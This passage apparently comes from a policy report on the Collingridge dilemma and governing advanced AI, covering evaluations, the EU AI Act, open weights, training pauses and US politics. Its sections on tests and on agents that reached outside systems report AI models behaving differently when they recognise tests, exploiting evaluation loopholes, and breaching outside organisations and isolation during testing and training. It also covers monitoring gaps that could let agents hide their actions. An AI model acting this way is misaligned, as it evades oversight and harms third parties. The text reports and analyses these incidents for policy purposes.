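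An approval can expire too. The European Union's 2009 pesticide law limited the first approval of an active ingredient to ten years, after which the manufacturer had to apply again and submit up-to-date evidence. This gives companies a reason to do the research, though regulators still have to check it.

Under staged approval, a product reaches more people only after it has passed a test on fewer. Suppose a drug quickly injures 1 person in 10,000, and every injury is easy to recognise. A regulator allows 1,000 people to take it, then another 10,000, then another 100,000, and then 10 million, and stops at the end of any stage in which someone is injured. The expected number of injuries is

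0.1 + (0.90 × 1) + (0.33 × 10) + (0.000015 × 1,000) ≈ 4,

where the number multiplying each later stage is the chance that the drug gets that far. If the company sold the drug to 10 million people at once, about 1,000 would be injured. But stages would not have exposed the harm from DES to daughters' fertility unless each one had lasted for decades.

Staged approval also fails if regulators are slow to withdraw a product. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on early evidence and required the company to run a larger trial. The results, published in 2019, showed no benefit. The company fought to keep the drug on sale, and the FDA did not withdraw it until 2023, more than three years after the results came out.

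A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a product on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere found that companies admitted to it raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. That suggests investors valued the regulator's attention, but it gives little evidence of whether customers were safer. Like other small trials, a sandbox can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear, and a regulator who works closely with a company may become reluctant to refuse it.

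### What correction cannot do

Croy objects that planners need foresight to decide how much flexibility to build in. They also need it to decide what kind. A hospital that expects its supplier to go bankrupt will insist on being able to move its records elsewhere, but that won't help if the real problem turns out to be theft of the records. De Jong adds that promises of flexibility often amount to no more than a periodic review. A review finds problems, but fixing them still takes money, authority and technical means.

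Some harms cannot be corrected. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a powerful quantum computer exists. Designing the computer to be easy to modify would not make those messages secret again. The only protection is to change the encryption before such a computer exists, which requires looking ahead.

Trial and error is also a poor method when the first error could be catastrophic. If each of 50 small experiments has a 1% chance of releasing an organism that nobody can contain, the chance of at least one release is

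1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Making the experiments smaller helps only if it also makes a release less likely or less harmful. Collingridge's advice to avoid decisions that cannot be taken in small steps would rule out such experiments, so for the worst dangers his approach has much the same result as the precautionary principle. But people can follow this advice only if they recognise in advance that an error would be irreversible, and chemists in 1930 did not know that CFCs would stay in the air for a century.

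### Who gets to correct a mistake

A decision can be easy to reverse and still stand for decades if the people it harms have no say. Collingridge blamed the survival of bad decisions partly on experts who work for the organisations they are meant to judge, and Genus and Stirling list three arrangements that he thought protected experts from criticism. One side can usually afford more experts than the other, a few scientists may dominate a field, as Kehoe did with lead, and officials may keep important facts secret. Collingridge wanted experts to argue openly for different sides and look for each other's mistakes, because he did not think they could be made neutral.

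Genus and Stirling consider this too narrow. Collingridge showed that the people affected by a technology were often absent from decisions about it, but he did not explain how to identify them beforehand, include them, or stop powerful groups from ignoring them. He also said little about ordinary citizens' part in developing a technology. In the medical records example, his criteria favour letting hospitals choose, but do not cover whether patients should have a vote on who can read their records.

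Genus and Stirling want wider public participation that brings disagreements into the open rather than steering everyone towards a consensus. They admit that researchers in responsible innovation have not solved the problem either. An organiser who decides whom to invite and what to ask can settle much of the outcome before the discussion begins. Participation also takes time and money, which companies can spare more easily than patients or factory workers. A government that wants to hear from people harmed by a technology may therefore have to pay for their experts as well as invite them to speak.

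## What can be known in time about advanced AI

A company can measure many of a frontier AI model's skills within weeks of training it. The model's effects take much longer to study, because they depend on what millions of people do with it. By the time researchers have measured these effects, the company has often replaced the model with a more capable one.

### The evidence dilemma

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned a regular scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on a risk with limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for more evidence, society may be left unprepared, and a sudden jump in what AI can do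 might make the risk impossible to reduce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) added that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but the reason not to wait is different. Collingridge worried about entrenchment, while Bengio and his colleagues worry mostly about the harm people could suffer before the evidence arrives. A government could therefore face the evidence dilemma even over a model that its maker could quickly switch off, if the model could do enough damage before then.

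Collingridge also assumed that people eventually learn what a technology does, though too late. With AI, the evidence can go out of date while researchers are still collecting it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a study in which the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems can complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes of human work in January 2025 to over two hours in August. That is a doubling roughly every four and a half months. If the trend continued, a study that took a year to run and publish would describe systems whose successors could handle tasks

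2^(12 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 6 times as long.

The review itself has had this problem. The experts finished writing the first edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced results for its model o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. Later in 2025, he and his colleagues began publishing updates between editions.

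### The EU's first draft

The European Commission proposed an AI Act early, in April 2021, and designed it around the AI products of the day. The proposal classified systems largely by their intended purpose, so a program for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and face strict requirements. It had no regime for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose and may screen applicants, write poems and repair software. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers developed many of their tools for task-specific AI, and that those tools rely on assumptions about it.

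The gap was partly avoidable, because OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many different tasks, 11 months before the proposal. EU member states began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021, and the European Parliament added its own after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The final Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". Negotiators could make this change fairly easily because the law was still a draft and no company had yet spent money complying with it.

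The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ calculations stays below the threshold however long it works on each question. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

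*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that the EU's AI Act answers Collingridge's dilemma because it intervenes early but includes flexible elements, such as supervised trials. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the future needs protection from the law, because new technologies repeatedly provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches established companies and replaces old legal principles with brittle special rules. The EU's experience gives both views some support. The Act's first draft needed a major addition within two years, as Dickinson might have predicted, but lawmakers made it before the Act took effect.

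In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in mid-2024 and found a consensus that the durability of AI law will depend more on how authorities apply it than on its scope or technical detail. The 29 were drawn from 203 people invited, and very few worked in industry, so other groups might not agree.

### What tests can show

Many AI companies promise to add specified protections if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous skill. This can help people learn enough to act sooner, but only if the tests work.

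Some tests have become too easy. METR warned in May 2026 that its set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A model that completes nearly all of the tasks would get much the same results whether its true limit was 20 hours or 200.

Other results go out of date within months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best AI score was 0.5%. By early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup. On the same day it scored 99.9% in another setup, which used OpenAI features designed to help it keep track of its earlier work. Regulators assessing what a model can do therefore also need to ask what software people will use with it.

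High test scores can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. In one study they cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. This made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

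Models can also increasingly tell a test from ordinary use, and in laboratory studies some of them behave differently when they do. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous tendency, and that its tests would reveal the tendency 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%.

Now suppose that a model with this tendency would recognise the tests 80% of the time and behave well whenever it did. The tests would then reveal the tendency only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous would still be

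(0.1 × 0.82) ÷ (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

The company would have the same clean result as before, but it would have learned very little.

People outside the companies know even less. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers have internal systems more capable than those they sell, and usually disclose little about their training data. A university can't check a developer's results by building its own version of a leading model, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

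### Why the same capability can do different amounts of harm

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson put AI among the technologies that are hard to govern because they are loosely defined. Parson, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, add that AI is a foundation for other technologies and may transform them. Many of AI's risks, like those of phones in cars, depend on how people respond to the technology.

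In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that society can reduce the harm from an AI capability even after it has spread. Suppose software can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. A bank that identifies callers by voice may lose a lot of money to fraud, while one that calls customers back on a known number may lose almost none. The software is the same for both banks, so a regulator could not learn how much fraud to expect by testing it more thoroughly.

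Researchers may still have time to observe the effects of advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, their adoption and their spread through society. If the later stages are slow, harms will build up gradually. But software can spread faster than cars did, since a company can put a new model into a product that hundreds of millions of people already use. The speed will probably vary, since a chatbot can change overnight but a hospital can take years to change how it treats patients.

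### A laboratory trial with novices

In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that models could troubleshoot virology procedures at an expert level by then. But a novice with expert advice may still fail to carry out the laboratory work.

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology-related laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the others with only the internet. In the results, published in February 2026, about 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

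This trial is better evidence about real effects than any written test, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. By the standard sample-size formula, it had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised the completion rate from about 7% to about 22%, so it would probably have missed a doubling. It is also weak evidence about people with more training, or about the models of 2026, for which no comparable trial seems to exist.

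The companies had to decide about safeguards before the results came out. Their caution may still have been sensible, because blocking a narrow set of dangerous requests has little effect on most users, and the harm from a biological weapon could be enormous.

### Young workers

Governments collect far more data on employment than on biological weapons, but economists still disagree about how AI has affected employment. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

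Studies published in 2026 differ on how young workers are faring in the jobs most exposed to AI. In March, economists at the AI company Anthropic reported no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in these jobs, and only tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for them. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University also found no widespread displacement, but reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

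Both findings could be right, because they measure different things. If a graduate cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in programming falls but unemployment does not rise.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. American interest rates began rising sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Economists can remove some of these influences by comparing young workers with older ones in the same company. But a company short of money may stop hiring beginners first, whether or not it uses AI. A randomised trial would settle the question, but few companies would let a researcher randomly choose which of their offices may use AI.

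### AI agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little human supervision, gained access to outside systems during tests and training that should have contained them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had been exchanging messages although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on internet access during training.

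Experts had foreseen part of this. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described modest progress in AI's ability to gain unauthorised access to computers and evade human oversight. Its February 2026 edition said that models were more often exploiting loopholes in evaluations. OpenAI had been treating new models as a high cybersecurity risk since that month. The companies were testing their agents because they knew the agents might be able to break into computers.

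The companies had not foreseen that the tests would endanger other organisations. They relied on barriers that failed, and nobody seems to have predicted publicly that hundreds of agents would cooperate in such an attack. The developers were also slow to find out. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

Testers can measure how often an AI model attacks targets outside its assignment, once they know to look for it. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which it had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The whole environment was simulated, so the institute could learn this without anyone being harmed.

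In Parson's scheme, these incidents belong with the dangers of research, which people understand very poorly but can control well. The handful of companies running the experiments could stop them, and did pause some of the work.

### Were the main risks foreseen?

There is a good case that AI's main risks were known early and that the information problem is therefore weaker for AI than for DES or CFCs. Parson and colleagues note that people have speculated about machines far more capable than humans since the early days of AI research. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), first published in 2021, used damage to politics from language models as one of its main examples. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed large-scale unemployment, terrorism using AI and loss of human control among the worst possible outcomes. Bengio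 says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and gives early signs of deception and cheating as examples.

But naming a possible disaster is much easier than knowing how likely it is, when it might happen or which measure a government could take to prevent it. Kolt (2024) argues that serious harms from AI are hard to predict because technical progress is hard to predict, and that new capabilities can appear without warning. Some harms have also been slower to appear than many people expected. For example, language models did not visibly transform the many elections of 2024, despite widespread fears.

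The lists also have gaps. The 2026 edition of the international review has a section on risks to human autonomy, which had no section of its own in 2025. It reports that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of those users show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. Nobody yet knows whether the apps cause this or lonely people use them more.

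Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a way to identify early warning signs of a feared outcome. Experts list the technical advances that might lead to it, then draw a diagram of which advances depend on which others. The advances that would make many of the rest possible are called "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous air. If one occurs, the public and its representatives should start debating what to do. The method can also reveal why experts disagree, which a survey of expected dates cannot. But its warnings depend on the experts drawing the right diagram, and Cremer and Whittlestone call it a prototype.

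### Anticipatory ethics and its critics

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends cautious speculation about AI and considers two kinds of objection to it. Some critics share Nordmann's worry that it distracts from the present, and add that discussing very powerful future AI spreads the industry's hype. Others doubt that anyone can predict a technology's effects from its design, because people and institutions shape how it is used.

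Lazar replies that analysts can ask what hazards and opportunities would follow if today's systems gained certain plausible abilities while society stayed roughly as it is. This doesn't require predicting the future as a whole. He calls the range of futures that can be studied this way the "technological horizon". For example, capable AI agents would enter an economy in which a few large companies already run the main online platforms. Lazar expects the agents to push towards a greater concentration of power. He does not say this is inevitable, and a government or a designer could try to prevent it.

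He thinks this kind of work is most worthwhile when technology is advancing quickly, new research could reach the public soon, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over them. He believes AI meets all four conditions, although he accepts that how quickly research reaches the public is disputed.

His main example of success is discrimination by software that helps make decisions about people. He thinks it has so far done less harm than the research literature might have led people to fear, because researchers exposed the biases early and proposed remedies. That may be right, but the harm would also be small if the researchers had exaggerated the danger. The warnings also did not prevent all of the harm. Eguiluz and colleagues report that courts and regulators have penalised the use of opaque AI systems in housing, credit, welfare and education.

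Lazar's approach is harder to apply to AI that would transform nearly every part of society. He argues that people can still study such AI usefully if it will resemble present systems and arrive in a world much like today's, and he thinks both are likely. But these are predictions too, and the second is weaker because AI that changes nearly everything would soon make the world unlike today's. The method is more reliable for the agents that companies already sell, since researchers can test a claim about them in a simulation before relying on it.

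## How hard advanced AI is becoming to control

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can alter it, restrict who uses it or switch it off within hours. In that respect a frontier model is far easier to control than a nuclear power station. It is harder to slow the companies that keep building more capable models, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

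### How strongly AI is entrenched

AI has spread quickly among individuals and more slowly among companies. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited census figures showing that 22% of American companies used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. The consultancy McKinsey found the same month that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%.

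Investment has grown faster. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's sales were running at nearly $70 billion a year, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Both revenue figures are unaudited, come from unnamed sources and project recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's user count comes from the company itself.

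The usual causes of entrenchment apply to AI unequally. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Cause | Strength in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Strong for data centres, weak for any one model | The same chips can run a safer model |
| Network effects | Weak | A chatbot is about as useful to someone whose friends use a different one |
| Dependent technologies | Moderate and growing | Companies build products and agents around a particular model |
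| Skills and habits | Moderate | Many people use AI weekly, but most American companies don't use it yet |
| Organised interests | Strong | Large companies, their investors and their suppliers all gain from growth |
| Competition | Strong | A company or state that slows down alone may fall behind |

A government could order companies to replace a dangerous model without making their data centres useless. An order to halve the computing power used for AI would cost the companies far more, and they would fight it much harder.

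Software can also become hard to change once organisations rely on it. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that this happens with opaque systems for scoring borrowers or assessing welfare claims. But one of their examples suggests that courts can still act. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights, and the government stopped using it.

The industry's growth may also give governments a financial interest in it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an economist at the trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, but a finance ministry that accepted the estimate would have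 a reason to oppose new rules.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish them, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The developer cannot monitor these copies, add safeguards to them or switch them off. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

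Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model that turns out to be dangerous. If a government persuades 99.9% of them to delete it, ten people still have it and can make more copies. The government can still stop cloud companies from offering the model and shops from selling products that contain it. That would reduce ordinary misuse, but it would do little to stop a determined criminal with her own computers.

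Open weights let a university study the model directly and a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company, and no supplier can cut either of them off. These benefits are the main reason not to ban open models merely because their release cannot be undone.

Closed models are still more capable than open ones. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of general ability from the research company Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of the other open models in its comparison. The gap in points is hard to convert into months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap in a particular dangerous skill may also differ from the gap in general ability.

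Society can use the lag to prepare. Suppose a company learns from tests in January that its closed model can break into a common type of software, and open models can do the same by July. Using the earlier terms, K is January and C is July, at least for measures that depend on controlling the model. Software makers who need four months to repair their products will finish in time, but those who need a year will still be vulnerable in July, even if the company withdraws its own model immediately.

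### What companies have been able to stop

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work in 2026 after its agents reached outside systems. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, and that stricter security caused significant costs and delays. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

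The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found several ways out, and the company fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

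These decisions show that a leading company can stop for weeks at considerable expense, but they are weak evidence that it could stop for a year, when rivals would have much longer to catch up. OpenAI also decided by itself when to start again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

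In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will stop.

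A pledge is also a poor guide to what a company will do. In August, six months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Outsiders can't rely on pledges or pauses, because companies can change either without anyone's permission.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. As Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% of yearly turnover is about 11 days' sales, so losing access to the European market could threaten it much more than the fine.

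The Commission has used its powers cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of the rules. In early December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies but might not begin them until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

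By January, about six months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. Limited staffing may be one reason for the delay. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Specialists surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues had expected the durability of AI law to depend mainly on how authorities applied it.

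Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is a harder problem, because the law contains exemptions for research and the agents broke out during tests and training. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will have strong powers over models on the market but much weaker ones over the experiments that precede their release.

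Europe has also delayed some of its rules. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties on high-risk AI, such as software for screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay was partly practical, because companies still lacked some of the technical standards they needed to comply. Ojanen and colleagues also link the proposal for the amendment to growing international competition.

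The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Regulators can press a few app stores even after a technology has spread, but stopping people who run an open model at home will be much harder.

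### American states and the federal government

Much of the American argument is about who may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. His administration has had mixed results:

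- Utah considered a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
- Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to give notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that it did so before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and the AI company xAI.
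- Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the industry had asked him to veto it.
- Illinois passed a law on audits of AI developers, and New York's law on frontier models takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Supporters of a single national law have a reasonable case. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, points to states that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do it. He says such conflicts are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A national law could remove these conflicts, but it could also set a weak standard that no state may improve on.

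Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from June that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four and a half months, it would double eight times in three years, a 256-fold increase. The trend may not last that long, but if it did, states would be unable to respond.

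A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new audit, incident-reporting and risk-transparency requirements on developers, so it could have blocked laws like Illinois's. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep stronger laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes.

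Elections can weaken the industry's political influence. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The president can still veto a bill. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

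### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to discuss AI's dangers while competing for the lead. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After a summit in Shenzhen later that month, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

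None of this limits what either country may build. In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he rejected any global regulation that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A warning channel is still useful because an AI agent that escapes in one country could attack computers in the other, and that country's government might think the attack was deliberate.

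Governments have more power over chips than over model weights, because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Even so, chip controls have gaps. Until November, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department then issued a rule to close this loophole. The United States has used the controls mainly to stay ahead of China. Controls meant to slow both countries would need China's cooperation, and a country has little reason to cooperate if it expects its rival to use the controls for advantage.

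### Which measures anyone can enforce

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety policies and training pauses | In use, but companies have changed or ended them | Only the company |
| White House accord with six technology companies | Signed in September, voluntary | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue and warning channel | Agreed | Nobody, though either side can withdraw |
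| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force, no fines yet | European Commission |
| EU ban on sexual images made without consent | In force | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| EU duties on high-risk AI | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Mainly national authorities, once they apply |
| State laws, such as those of Illinois and New York | Passed, but at risk from federal action | State authorities |
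| FRONTIER Act | A bill under revision | Nobody yet |

Voluntary measures have been the fastest response. OpenAI paused its training within weeks of the July attack, whereas the Commission was still assessing the company's answers in December. But companies are most likely to abandon a voluntary measure when it becomes expensive, which may also be when the public needs it most.

### Policies that respond to evidence

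Several proposals for escaping the Collingridge dilemma involve deciding now what will happen if certain evidence appears. Each requires someone to obtain the evidence and someone to insist on the response.

Many companies already make capability-triggered commitments, which are promises to add protections if tests reveal a dangerous skill. OpenAI acted on one in August, when it decided that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It extended its strictest monitoring to the model without having to wait for someone to misuse it.

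The trigger has to be well below the dangerous level, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks. It tests every three months and needs two more months to install safeguards, and its tests detect only half of a model's true ability. If ability doubles every four and a half months, the company should act when the tests show

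40 ÷ (2 × 2^(5 ÷ 4.5)) ≈ 9 hours.

With a trigger at 20 hours, the model could pass the dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, even though the trigger might look cautious. To do this calculation, the company needs to know the dangerous level, the rate of progress and how much its tests miss. It will be unsure of all three, and a rival could gain by choosing values that suit it. An outside body therefore needs to approve the triggers and have the power to act when a company ignores them.

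Incident reporting requires less foresight, since companies report what has already gone wrong. It works well in aviation. But a company can report only what it notices, and Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Regulators would also need to know how much the agents were used, because ten incidents in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than ten in ten million. To make companies report honestly, a law needs to penalise those that fail to report incidents and protect employees who disclose them.

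Outside auditors can find weaknesses in a company's safeguards that the company doesn't know about, as METR and Redwood did in their review. They also need to test the repairs, publish their findings, and report to someone who can stop the work if the company refuses to fix a fault. Carvão and colleagues note that an industry can capture its regulators without corruption, through its greater expertise and through people moving between industry and regulator. The same could happen to auditors who depend on a few AI companies for access and income. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditors and paying them from a charge on the whole industry.

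In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combined several of these ideas in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could see experiments that the public never hears about, but the company could remove them unless a law gave them a right to stay.

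Coordinating the pace is much harder. Companies would have to agree on what to limit, such as the computing power in one training run, and each would need proof that the others were complying. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break competition law unless governments allowed it. The agreement would also have to include nearly every leading developer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Only governments could bind a company that refused, and they would need an agreement with each other to bind companies in both the United States and China.

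### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies. They think governments should concentrate on making society resilient by strengthening defences, detecting harm early and recovering quickly, whichever models people use. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, for three main reasons.

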